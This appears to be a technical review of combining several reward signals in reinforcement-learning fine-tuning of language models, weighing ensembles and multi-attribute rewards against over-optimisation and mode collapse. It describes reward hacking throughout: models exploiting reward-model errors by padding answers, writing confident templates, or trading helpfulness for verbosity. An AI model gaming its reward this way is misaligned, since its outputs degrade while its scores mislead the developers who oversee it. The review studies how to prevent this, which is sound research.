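# Combining several reward signals in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: effects on over-optimisation and mode collapse, and comparison with a single reward

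## Reward signals, over-optimisation and mode collapse

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in building a language or image model, after the model has learned from a large body of examples and can already produce fluent text or plausible pictures. Developers have the model generate outputs, give each a numerical score, and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score, called the reward signal, stands in for something harder to measure, usually what people want from the model.

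Training too hard against a reward signal can cause over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the outputs get worse. It can also cause mode collapse, where the outputs narrow to a few kinds of answer even though many good ones exist. Developers often train against a composite reward, which combines two or more reward signals, partly to avoid these failures. Researchers disagree about whether this works and whether one good reward signal would do as well.

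### Training against a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two outputs for the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each output a score R. The scores are fitted so that the probability of people preferring output A to output B equals 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. A language model can judge the outputs instead of annotators. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly, which gives a verifiable reward.

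Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these reward signals are approximations. A reward model picks up the authoritative tone and tidy formatting that annotators tended to approve. A judge model's biases pass into the reward. An answer checker gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation. Reward hacking means gaining reward through errors like these instead of through better outputs.

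Each training step samples outputs for a prompt, scores them, and changes the model's weights to make the better ones more probable. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the direction that raises expected reward, which is the average, over sampled outputs, of the reward times the gradient of the output's log-probability. Raw rewards make this estimate noisy, so algorithms subtract the model's expected score from each reward to get the advantage. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

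Nothing so far stops the model from drifting anywhere the reward happens to be high. Developers therefore usually charge for drift, and the objective becomes

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an output, π the output distribution of the model in training and π₀ that of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the trained model's outputs. It is zero for an unchanged model. A model that kept only a tenth of its former outputs, in their old proportions, would have moved log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The weight β sets the price per nat.

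The experiments repeatedly use three ways of applying a reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of RLHF, trains an extra network, called a critic, to predict the reward from a partial output, and uses its predictions to estimate an advantage for each token. It also clips the update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved more than a set fraction in the favoured direction.

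Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, without any training. Its distance from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops PPO's critic. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs and compares them with one another:

advantage of output i = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

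If a checker passes one output in a group of four, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct output therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the reward's original scale, which matters when the reward is a sum of several rewards.

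### Over-optimisation

Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, with which it is easily confused. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model scores better on the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer reflects what people cared about.

Measuring over-optimisation with human labels is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold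 reward rose and then fell.

One riddle from their appendix gives the flavour: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Single questions are erratic (by 30,000 samples the winner was a pothole, which the gold model liked), but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL distance, Gao and colleagues fitted

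best-of-n: gold reward = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a is the early rate of gain, and b is the rate at which optimisation reduces that gain. (The paper calls them α and β, but this report renames them to avoid confusion with the KL weight.) For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, where it reaches a²/4b. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), so even a modest fall in b moves it to a much larger d. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

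With larger reward models, the gold reward peaked higher and at a greater KL distance. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the coefficient a barely changed with reward-model size, while b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data improved results, but going over the same data four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance.

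In this setup, a higher KL penalty coefficient β made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL distance, but did not raise the curve. The penalty therefore only had the effect of early stopping, which casts some doubt on standard practice. Lambert states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be sensitive to training settings, so one set of runs probably does not settle the question.

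Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better within that data, for example, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random error alone would make the gold reward level off, but not fall. Suppose the reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the real share of any gain in reward is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of each gain is real, so true quality never declines.

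Because a gold model stands in for human judgement, this design cannot measure the gap between what labellers choose and what they actually want. Correlation between reward models may also make the synthetic setting unlike the real one. Lambert describes a check using human preference data, in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised against only one. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

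The weak spot in the 2022 laws was data, since the coefficients did not follow a clean rule as the number of comparisons grew. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of n draws beats the average by about s·√(2 log n). A KL budget of K nats buys roughly what eᴷ draws would, so the gain cannot exceed s·√(2K). The data impose a ceiling of the same shape, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and nobody can do better than pick the best of those. Up to constants, the achievable gain is therefore

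√(min(log M, K))

In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps little, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only a quarter. The data ceiling applies to any method of extracting a reward from the comparisons, so within this theory several reward models trained on the same comparisons can get closer to the ceiling than one does but cannot pass it. However, the theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, which leaves out most of what lets a real reward model generalise.

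The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed √(log M) closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, against 0.571 for a straight line in M). For that reward model, log M fitted the results almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better once the labels were noisy, so the evidence for the square root comes mostly from the larger reward models. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of stored samples that imitates KL-penalised training. They did not train a language model against the reward or use human preferences.

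### Mode collapse

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the problem as reasoning models converging on a limited set of solutions and neglecting other valid ones. Reduced variety is a problem only when the neglected solutions are valid, since a model that stops making arithmetic mistakes also becomes less varied.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to separate harmless from harmful losses of variety. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks from Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose developers released checkpoints from every training stage. On a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the lost variety remained missing after they excluded incorrect outputs. On a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38%, so most of that loss came from the disappearance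 of wrong answers.

A model can also lose variety within a prompt or across prompts. In the first case, it might write nearly the same poem about rain each time it is asked, yet write a quite different one about tax. In the second, its answers to everything might share one structure and tone. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of variety in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampling 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. To measure variety within a prompt, they computed a diversity score for each set of 16 and averaged the results. To measure it across prompts, they took one output from each prompt and scored that collection. Training with PPO at β = 0.05 substantially reduced variety within a prompt, compared with the supervised model it started from. Variety across prompts fell less, and only on some measures.

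Researchers measure variety in several ways, which differ in what they count as a difference. Three common measures are:

- Self-BLEU compares word sequences. It treats each output in turn as a candidate and the rest as references, and averages the overlap, so a high score means low variety.
- Embedding distance compares meaning. A separate network turns each output into a vector, and the measure is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs.
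- The Vendi score estimates how many different outputs a set really contains. It builds a table of pairwise similarities, scales the table so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) explains that a score of m means a set is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items. For example, two copies each of two completely dissimilar stories score exactly 2. The score also depends on how often each item appears, so 15 copies of one story plus a single unrelated one score only about 1.26. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that give rare items more weight.

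Different measures of diversity can give opposite results. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base Olmo model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning version, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model wrote more similar stories with a wider vocabulary, which would have looked like an improvement if only word overlap had been measured. Across all 15 tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, out of a possible 16.

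For questions with checkable answers, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, or count the distinct answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found fewer distinct answers after reinforcement learning, even on questions the model had not yet solved, where more variety would have been useful. Researchers need to report correctness alongside these counts. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) warns that an extra solution can pass the checker and still be risky or resource-intensive to run.

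The Olmo checkpoints also show that diversity can be lost before any reward is applied. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's embedding distance in supervised fine-tuning, then regained about 4 points in reinforcement learning. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. A fair test of a reward therefore compares the trained model with the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began, not with the original base model. Narrowing is also not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports models whose outputs are more varied than the target data.

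### One failure without the other

The finished Olmo models beat the base model in more than 97% of story comparisons, but their stories had 63% less variety on the same prompts. A language model judged the comparisons, so the win rate is itself a proxy, but such a wide margin makes it unlikely that the stories got worse. This looks like mode collapse without over-optimisation. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scoring outputs one at a time would never reveal mode collapse, because each output from a collapsed model can be good on its own.

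There is less direct evidence of over-optimisation without mode collapse, since Gao and colleagues tracked gold reward and did not measure variety. But it is easy to construct an example. If a reward model rewards length too much, a language model could learn to pad every answer, which lowers quality, while still covering the same range of ideas as before. Gao and colleagues do mention that, in other experiments, they saw very long answers where short ones would have been better.

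Fixing one failure may therefore not fix the other. A perfectly accurate reward would end over-optimisation, but training could still lead the model to give mostly whichever good answer scored slightly higher than the others.

### What "combining rewards" can mean

The phrase covers three practices with different aims.

In an ensemble, developers train several reward models to predict the same preferences and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest, to try to get a more accurate reward. In the noise example above, averaging four equally noisy estimates with independent errors would raise the share of each gain that is real from a half to four fifths. Averaging would not reduce any error that all four share.

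Other composite rewards combine scores for different attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and correct formatting, to cover more of what people want. The usual method is a weighted sum, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, with weights that the developers choose. The result is still a single number, so depending on the weights, a helpful answer with a harmful passage can score the same as a harmless but less helpful one.

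A third practice adds a diversity reward to a measure of quality. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that added Self-BLEU and embedding terms to the reward for a model that writes test prompts for other models, because repeated tests are of little use. Unlike the other reward components, a diversity reward scores each output in relation to what else the model produced.

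Evidence about one way of combining rewards does not carry over to the others. An ensemble that delays over-optimisation may have no effect on variety, and a diversity reward may make outputs more varied while leaving the quality component as easy to exploit as before. Kirk and colleagues call the KL penalty an auxiliary reward, and by that definition nearly every RLHF run already combines two rewards. But the penalty measures distance from the starting model rather than output quality, so it does not count as a component of a composite reward. A fair single-reward baseline uses the same training run, including the KL penalty, with one reward signal tuned as carefully as the composite.

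Researchers who favour composites argue that an output that wrongly scores well on one reward signal will seldom do so on several, so combining signals delays over-optimisation. Sceptics answer that signals built from similar data and models share errors, which training will exploit. Others attribute mode collapse to the training objective, which can favour a few high-scoring answers however many signals are combined. Some hold that a single well-built, carefully tuned reward works as well as a composite and has fewer parts that can go wrong.

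## The view that several rewards are harder to exploit than one

Supporters of composite rewards make two arguments. The first is that an output that exploits an error in one signal is unlikely to exploit errors in several at once, which is a reason to use ensembles. The second is that if a reward omits something people care about, the model will lose it during training in exchange for a small gain in whatever the reward does measure, which is a reason to combine components that measure different things.

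### When reward models err independently

Suppose a reward model scores 5% of bad answers above good ones. If five reward models make this mistake independently, the probability that all five make it on a given bad answer is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

It would take about 20 bad answers, on average, to find one that fools a single reward model, and about 3.2 million to find one that fools all five. By the best-of-n formula, drawing 20 samples moves the output distribution about 2 nats from the starting model, and drawing 3.2 million moves it about 14 nats. Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n runs, at 60,000 samples, reached about 10 nats.

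How much of this protection survives depends on how developers combine the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for an ensemble of k reward models:

- Mean: R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k
- Worst case: R = the lowest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ
- Variance-penalised: R = mean − λ · variance, where the variance is taken over the k scores and λ sets the price of disagreement

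If four reward models score a bad answer at 1 and a fifth scores it at 9, while all five score a decent answer at 2, the mean ranks the bad answer higher, by 2.6 to 2. Using the worst-case (lowest) score instead ranks the decent answer higher, by 2 to 1. So does a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, because the bad answer's variance of 10.24 lowers its reward to 2.6 − 5.12 = −2.52, while the decent answer's reward stays at 2.

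The mean protects least because one large error can shift it. Averaging over five models divides one model's error by five, but training can still lead to outputs where that error is large enough to raise the mean substantially. A larger ensemble also has more errors that can be exploited. The chance that at least one of five models overrates a given bad answer is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for one model. The figure of 3 in 10 million therefore applies to the worst-case rule, which fails only when all five models overrate the answer.

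The worst-case rule more often makes the opposite mistake of underrating good answers. If each reward model also underrates 5% of good answers, the lowest score will be too low for about 23% of them. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that this caution can reduce performance. The variance penalty is gentler, but developers have to choose a λ that suits the scale of the rewards. None of the three rules corrects an error that all the reward models share.

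### Ensembles against over-optimisation

Coste and colleagues tested the rules by repeating Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design with open models. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model and took the gold reward from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They then trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate or more.

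Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a distance of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles finished with a gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

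These percentages compare the ends of the runs, after over-optimisation had lowered the single models' results. Stopping at the single model's peak would have narrowed the gap. However, finding that peak requires an outside measure of quality, and the timing matters less with an ensemble that keeps improving.

The ensembles were less effective under PPO, where the worst-case and variance-penalised rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it without a notable loss of gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to avoid over-optimisation, which reduced gold reward significantly. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, since a large penalty prevents the later decline in gold reward by also preventing much of the earlier gain.

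The PPO comparison was reasonably fair to the single reward, because for their main results Coste and colleagues chose the β that gave each method its best final score. With noisy labels, the single reward model did best at a β of 0.01, even though it still over-optimised there. Raising β to 0.2 prevented this but lowered the final score by more than the over-optimisation had. At every β they tried, the two conservative rules matched or beat the single-model average.

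They also measured how much the five reward models disagreed during PPO, which gives some evidence about why the rules work. With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised their mean, but only by about 20% when it maximised the variance-penalised reward. Training on the mean apparently moved the language model towards outputs that some reward models overrated and others did not, as the argument about errors predicts.

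The benefit persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the language model being trained, and across different amounts of preference data. Four ensemble members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked. However, the experiments used one set of instructions and one small language model, and many of the PPO comparisons used a single training seed. Coste and colleagues judged success by gold reward and win rates, neither of which would reveal a loss of variety.

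Running several reward models also takes more memory and time. To reduce this, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tried one shared network with three small scoring layers, or heads. Each head gives a score, and training uses the lowest. They compared this with three full reward models and with an ordinary single one, using a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and three seeds per method.

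The three-headed model reached about the same gold reward as the three full models, and both avoided the decline that PPO showed with a single reward. It also needed one pass over the preference data, whereas the team trained each full model for three. The team stopped at three heads, citing Coste and colleagues as finding no gain from more, although that paper's results show a gain from a fourth ensemble member.

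This result is slightly surprising because all three heads use the same features, so no head can detect a flaw in an answer that the shared network fails to represent. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work on summarisation in which disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. They suggest that the more open-ended questions in their data may explain their better result, but they did not test this.

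### Rewards that leave something out

An ensemble does not help with an attribute that none of its members measures. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person whose utility depends on several attributes and an agent whose reward covers only some of them, with limited resources forcing trade-offs. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions under which indefinitely optimising any such incomplete reward drives the person's utility arbitrarily low.

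Suppose, for example, that an assistant divides 10 units of effort between four attributes of an answer, and the user's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. An equal split gives a utility of 4 × log 2.5, or about 3.7. Now suppose the reward is the sum for only three of the attributes. Effort spent on the fourth doesn't raise the reward, so optimisation keeps moving it to the other three. When 0.01 units remain on the fourth, the three rewarded attributes contribute about 3.6 to utility and the fourth contributes −4.6, for a total of −1.0. At 0.0001 units the total is −5.6, and it keeps falling without limit as the remaining effort approaches zero. Over the same shift from an equal split, the reward rises only from 2.7 to 3.6.

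The size of the loss depends on how far utility can fall when an attribute is neglected. If utility were a sum of square roots, abandoning the fourth attribute would lower the total only from 6.3 to 5.5. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) made much the same point, and gave as a rough summary of the theorem that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad region. NeurIPS's published summary review also recorded doubts about how far the result applies to current real-world systems.

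The result supports composite rewards only indirectly. It covers every incomplete reward, so a composite that counts three attributes out of four can be exploited in the same way as one that counts two. A single reward model that responded to all four attributes would do as well as four separate components, because the benefit comes from completeness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies are a reward that can refer to the full state of the world, and letting the person revise the reward over time. The reviewer also lists an agent that limits its impact on the world. A KL penalty has a similar effect, because it stops optimisation before it reaches the extremes that the theorem describes.

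In practice nobody can list every attribute of a good answer, so the useful question is whether adding a few helps.

### Preferences and attributes in one reward model

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a reward model on both the usual human preferences between answers and attribute labels, which here rate a single answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The model has one shared network with two heads. The preference head learns from the choices, using the formula for preference probability given earlier, and the attribute head learns to predict the ratings by minimising squared error. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both kinds of label shape the shared network.

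The team proved a link between the heads. Under their assumptions, every answer satisfies

average attribute score ≥ c · preference score − ε

where c and ε are constants. The central assumption is that answers people prefer also tend to get higher attribute ratings in total. The stronger that tendency, the larger c is. The constant ε covers the part of the attribute scores that has nothing to do with preference. A high preference score therefore guarantees a minimum average attribute score, even if nobody consults the attribute head. Without attribute training c is zero and the guarantee disappears.

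The theorem guarantees a higher lower bound on the attribute scores, but it doesn't show that the scores rise, and a large ε could make the bound useless. More importantly, these scores are the reward model's own predictions, so an output that both heads score wrongly could still satisfy the inequality.

According to a second theorem, training on both attribute ratings and preferences should, with enough data, give more precise estimates of the shared network's parameters and lower the error of each head, because the ratings add information about those parameters. The theorem assumes that the model's systematic error is close to zero. This assumption is least likely to hold for outputs unlike the training data, which over-optimisation usually involves.

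The experiments tested that harder case by taking the reward model's training data from one collection and the optimisation prompts from another. The language model and the reward models used Gemma 2B, a small open model, and PPO ran without a KL penalty. With the joint reward model, gold reward rose under both PPO and best-of-n, and ended well above that of the alternatives. One alternative, ODIN, trains separate rewards for quality and length. Its gold reward rose modestly under best-of-n but fell under PPO, so dealing with length alone was not enough.

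Zhang and colleagues also tracked the five attributes during PPO. With an ordinary preference-only reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. This looks very much like the sacrifice that the argument about omissions predicts. With the joint reward, all five rose. The scores came from the joint model's own attribute head, so they are stronger evidence about the ordinary reward than about the joint one. The gold reward, which came from a separate 7-billion-parameter model, was consistent with these scores in both cases. When the team repeated the test with reward models based on the larger Mistral 7B, the ordinary reward no longer led to clear reward hacking, though the joint one still did better.

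Combining two separate models worked less well. Zhang and colleagues trained a preference model and an attribute model independently and used both scores. This pair beat ODIN, but under best-of-n it did worse than the preference model alone, because the weak attribute model made the combined score worse.

The weakness shows up on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The figures below are average percentages. The joint and attribute-only models used 20,000 human-rated answers alongside the smaller preference set, and 240,000 answers rated by a GPT model alongside the larger one.

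| Base model and number of preferences | Preferences only | Ensemble of three | Attributes only | Joint, preference head | Joint, attribute head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 65.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |

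Attribute-only models scored lower than preference-only models in three of the four settings and tied in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues blame scarce or low-quality ratings, and they also found that the style scores were noisy. On pairs of answers written in the same style, the attribute-only model's complexity scores varied more than its helpfulness scores, so complexity differences that should have been near zero could decide the ranking. Joint training removed most of that noise.

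The joint model gained more over the preference-only model than the ensemble did, which suggests that adding a different kind of label can help more than adding copies of the same reward model. Part of the gain might come from more labelled data. In a smaller test, the team controlled for this by converting one set of attribute ratings into preferences and training on both versions. The preference head's score still rose, from 52.9 to 56.4, though both figures are close to the 50 that guessing would give on pairs.

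A better single-reward baseline also narrows the gap. GRM, which trains on preferences while keeping the model's ability to generate text, came within 0.3 to 1.5 points of the joint model's preference head in benchmark accuracy when its best variant was used in each setting. It did worse once language models were optimised against it, so benchmark accuracy is not a sufficient measure, but most of the joint model's advantage over a plain preference model does not require attribute ratings.

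In this experiment, optimising against the preference head alone worked about as well as optimising against the average of both heads. The second kind of label improved the reward model during its training, and the language model then trained against a single score. The result supports using more kinds of human judgement, but it equally supports building one better reward.

### Two signals without an answer key

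Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, provide a more direct test, because their language models train against both signals at once. They taught models to solve mathematics problems without giving them access to correct answers. The rewards come from the model's own behaviour:

- Cluster voting rewards agreement. The model produces seven solutions to a problem, and each earns the share of readable answers that match its own. If four solutions say 12, two say 15 and one gives no readable answer, the rewards are 4/6, 2/6 and 0.
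- Self-certainty rewards confidence. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the reward measures how far those probabilities are, on average, from being equal.

The team standardised each signal within the group of seven, weighted the signals equally, and trained with GRPO. They also used KL-Cov, which penalises large changes to the probabilities of the tokens most responsible for making the model too predictable. In each batch, it selects the 2% of tokens whose log-probability is most strongly aligned with the solution's advantage.

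Each signal failed differently when used alone. With self-certainty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family learned to write short, confident templates. Its average solution shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100, and its entropy, a measure of how spread out its next-token probabilities are, fell from 2.4 nats to 0.08 by step 60. With voting, it wrote longer and less predictable solutions, but they ended in the same dominant answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, dropped from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140.

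Combining the signals might help because each penalises the other's failure. Rambling solutions score lower on self-certainty, and confident solutions whose answers disagree get fewer votes. The next table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent at its best checkpoint and at the end of training. MATH500 is a set of competition problems.

| Reward | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, end | MATH500, best | MATH500, end |
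|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 75.0 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 1.4 |
| Self-certainty | 72.9 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 0.0 |
| Self-certainty with KL-Cov | 72.6 | below 1 | 51.2 | below 1 |
| Both signals | 73.2 | 1.1 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| Both signals with KL-Cov | 73.0 | 64.9 | 55.0 | 50.6 |
| Correct answers | 74.9 | 73.2 | 59.0 | 56.0 |

Training lasted 340 steps, except that the voting run and the run with self-certainty and KL-Cov ended at step 280.

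At this size, adding the second signal delayed collapse but did not prevent it. The model trained on self-certainty alone fell below half its best accuracy by step 160 on both tests. With voting added, that happened at step 260 on GSM8K and step 240 on MATH500, a delay of 80 to 100 steps (Joarder and colleagues put it at about 60 in their text). Adding KL-Cov to self-certainty raised GSM8K accuracy at step 160 from 22.4% to 46.2%, but the model still collapsed after step 200. Only the model trained with both signals and KL-Cov lasted the full run. The reported ablations do not include voting with KL-Cov, so one signal plus the penalty might have been enough.

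In a 3-billion-parameter model, adding the second signal improved accuracy more than adding KL-Cov did. With self-certainty alone, the model ended at 0.0% on GSM8K and 0.8% on MATH500. With both signals but no KL-Cov, it ended at 80.4% and 47.4%. Adding KL-Cov left GSM8K almost unchanged at 80.1% and raised MATH500 to 62.2%. The second signal therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement on MATH500, the harder test, and KL-Cov for the rest. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact shares could easily change with another seed.

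Combining the signals did not raise peak accuracy. On both tests, voting alone gave the smaller model the highest peak of any method trained without correct answers. Someone with a few hundred solved problems could monitor accuracy, stop the voting run around step 60 and get a model at least as good as the one the composite produced. The composite is useful when no such check is available, which is the situation it was designed for.

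The experiment provides little evidence about mode collapse. Voting explicitly rewards the model for repeating the same answer, which is reasonable for a problem with one correct answer but would be a poor choice for a request for story ideas. It is somewhat reassuring that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with both signals and KL-Cov solved 88.2% of MATH500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 90.6% for a model trained on correct answers. But this measure does not show how many different methods the model still uses.

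Without KL-Cov, the smaller model trained on both signals eventually produced short, template-like solutions, much like those from training on self-certainty alone. A model that confidently repeats one answer can score well on both signals whether or not the answer is right. Voting and self-certainty measure different things, but both come from the model in training and tend to reward predictability, so the probability of fooling both is not simply the product of the probabilities of fooling each.

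## The view that combined rewards share the same errors

The figure of 3 in 10 million in the previous section holds only if the five reward models make their mistakes independently. Critics of composite rewards doubt this. Reward models usually learn from the same preference data and start from the same language model, and the language models that act as judges learned from much the same text. Both kinds of model therefore tend to overrate the same bad answers, and training against their combined reward leads the trained model to produce those answers.

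### What one common error does to the odds

Keep the five reward models that each overrate 5% of bad answers, but suppose that 1% of bad answers fool every model, perhaps because annotators tended to like something superficial about them. To keep its total at 5%, each model then overrates about 4% of the remaining bad answers, independently of the others. With k models, the chance that a bad answer fools all of them is

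0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404ᵏ

This comes to 5% for one model, 1.16% for two, 1.007% for three and 1.00001% for five. Adding more models cannot bring it below 1%.

Five models now fail together about 32,000 times as often as they would with independent errors. A search goes through about 100 bad answers, on average, to find one on which all five fail, instead of 3.2 million. By the best-of-n formula, a search of that size moves the output distribution about 3.6 nats from the starting model, compared with 2 nats for a single reward model and 14 for five independent ones. Nearly all of the ensemble's benefit comes from adding the second model.

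This shared error is easy to miss because the correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.19. A rate of 1% also understates its effect on training, because answers that every model scores too highly can grow from a tiny share of the outputs to most of them.

### Reward models trained on the same preferences

Gleave and Irving (2022) reported an early negative result in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They made several copies of one pre-trained language model, gave each a new, randomly initialised final layer, and trained each on a different random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. Disagreement between the copies did not reliably show which predictions to distrust, as it should have if their errors had been independent.

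Disagreement between the copies predicted their errors poorly. Collecting human labels for the pairs with the most disagreement improved accuracy no more than labelling random pairs. In a second test, a model trained on the full dataset supplied the labels, so Gleave and Irving could measure each error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model.

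Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested that suspicion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pre-trained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text that each model saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with their source.

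The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 higher than an unselected one. The gain was 89% as large when measured with reward models from the same pre-training run, and 76% as large with reward models from other runs. Models from the same run therefore missed about half of the exaggeration that models from other runs detected.

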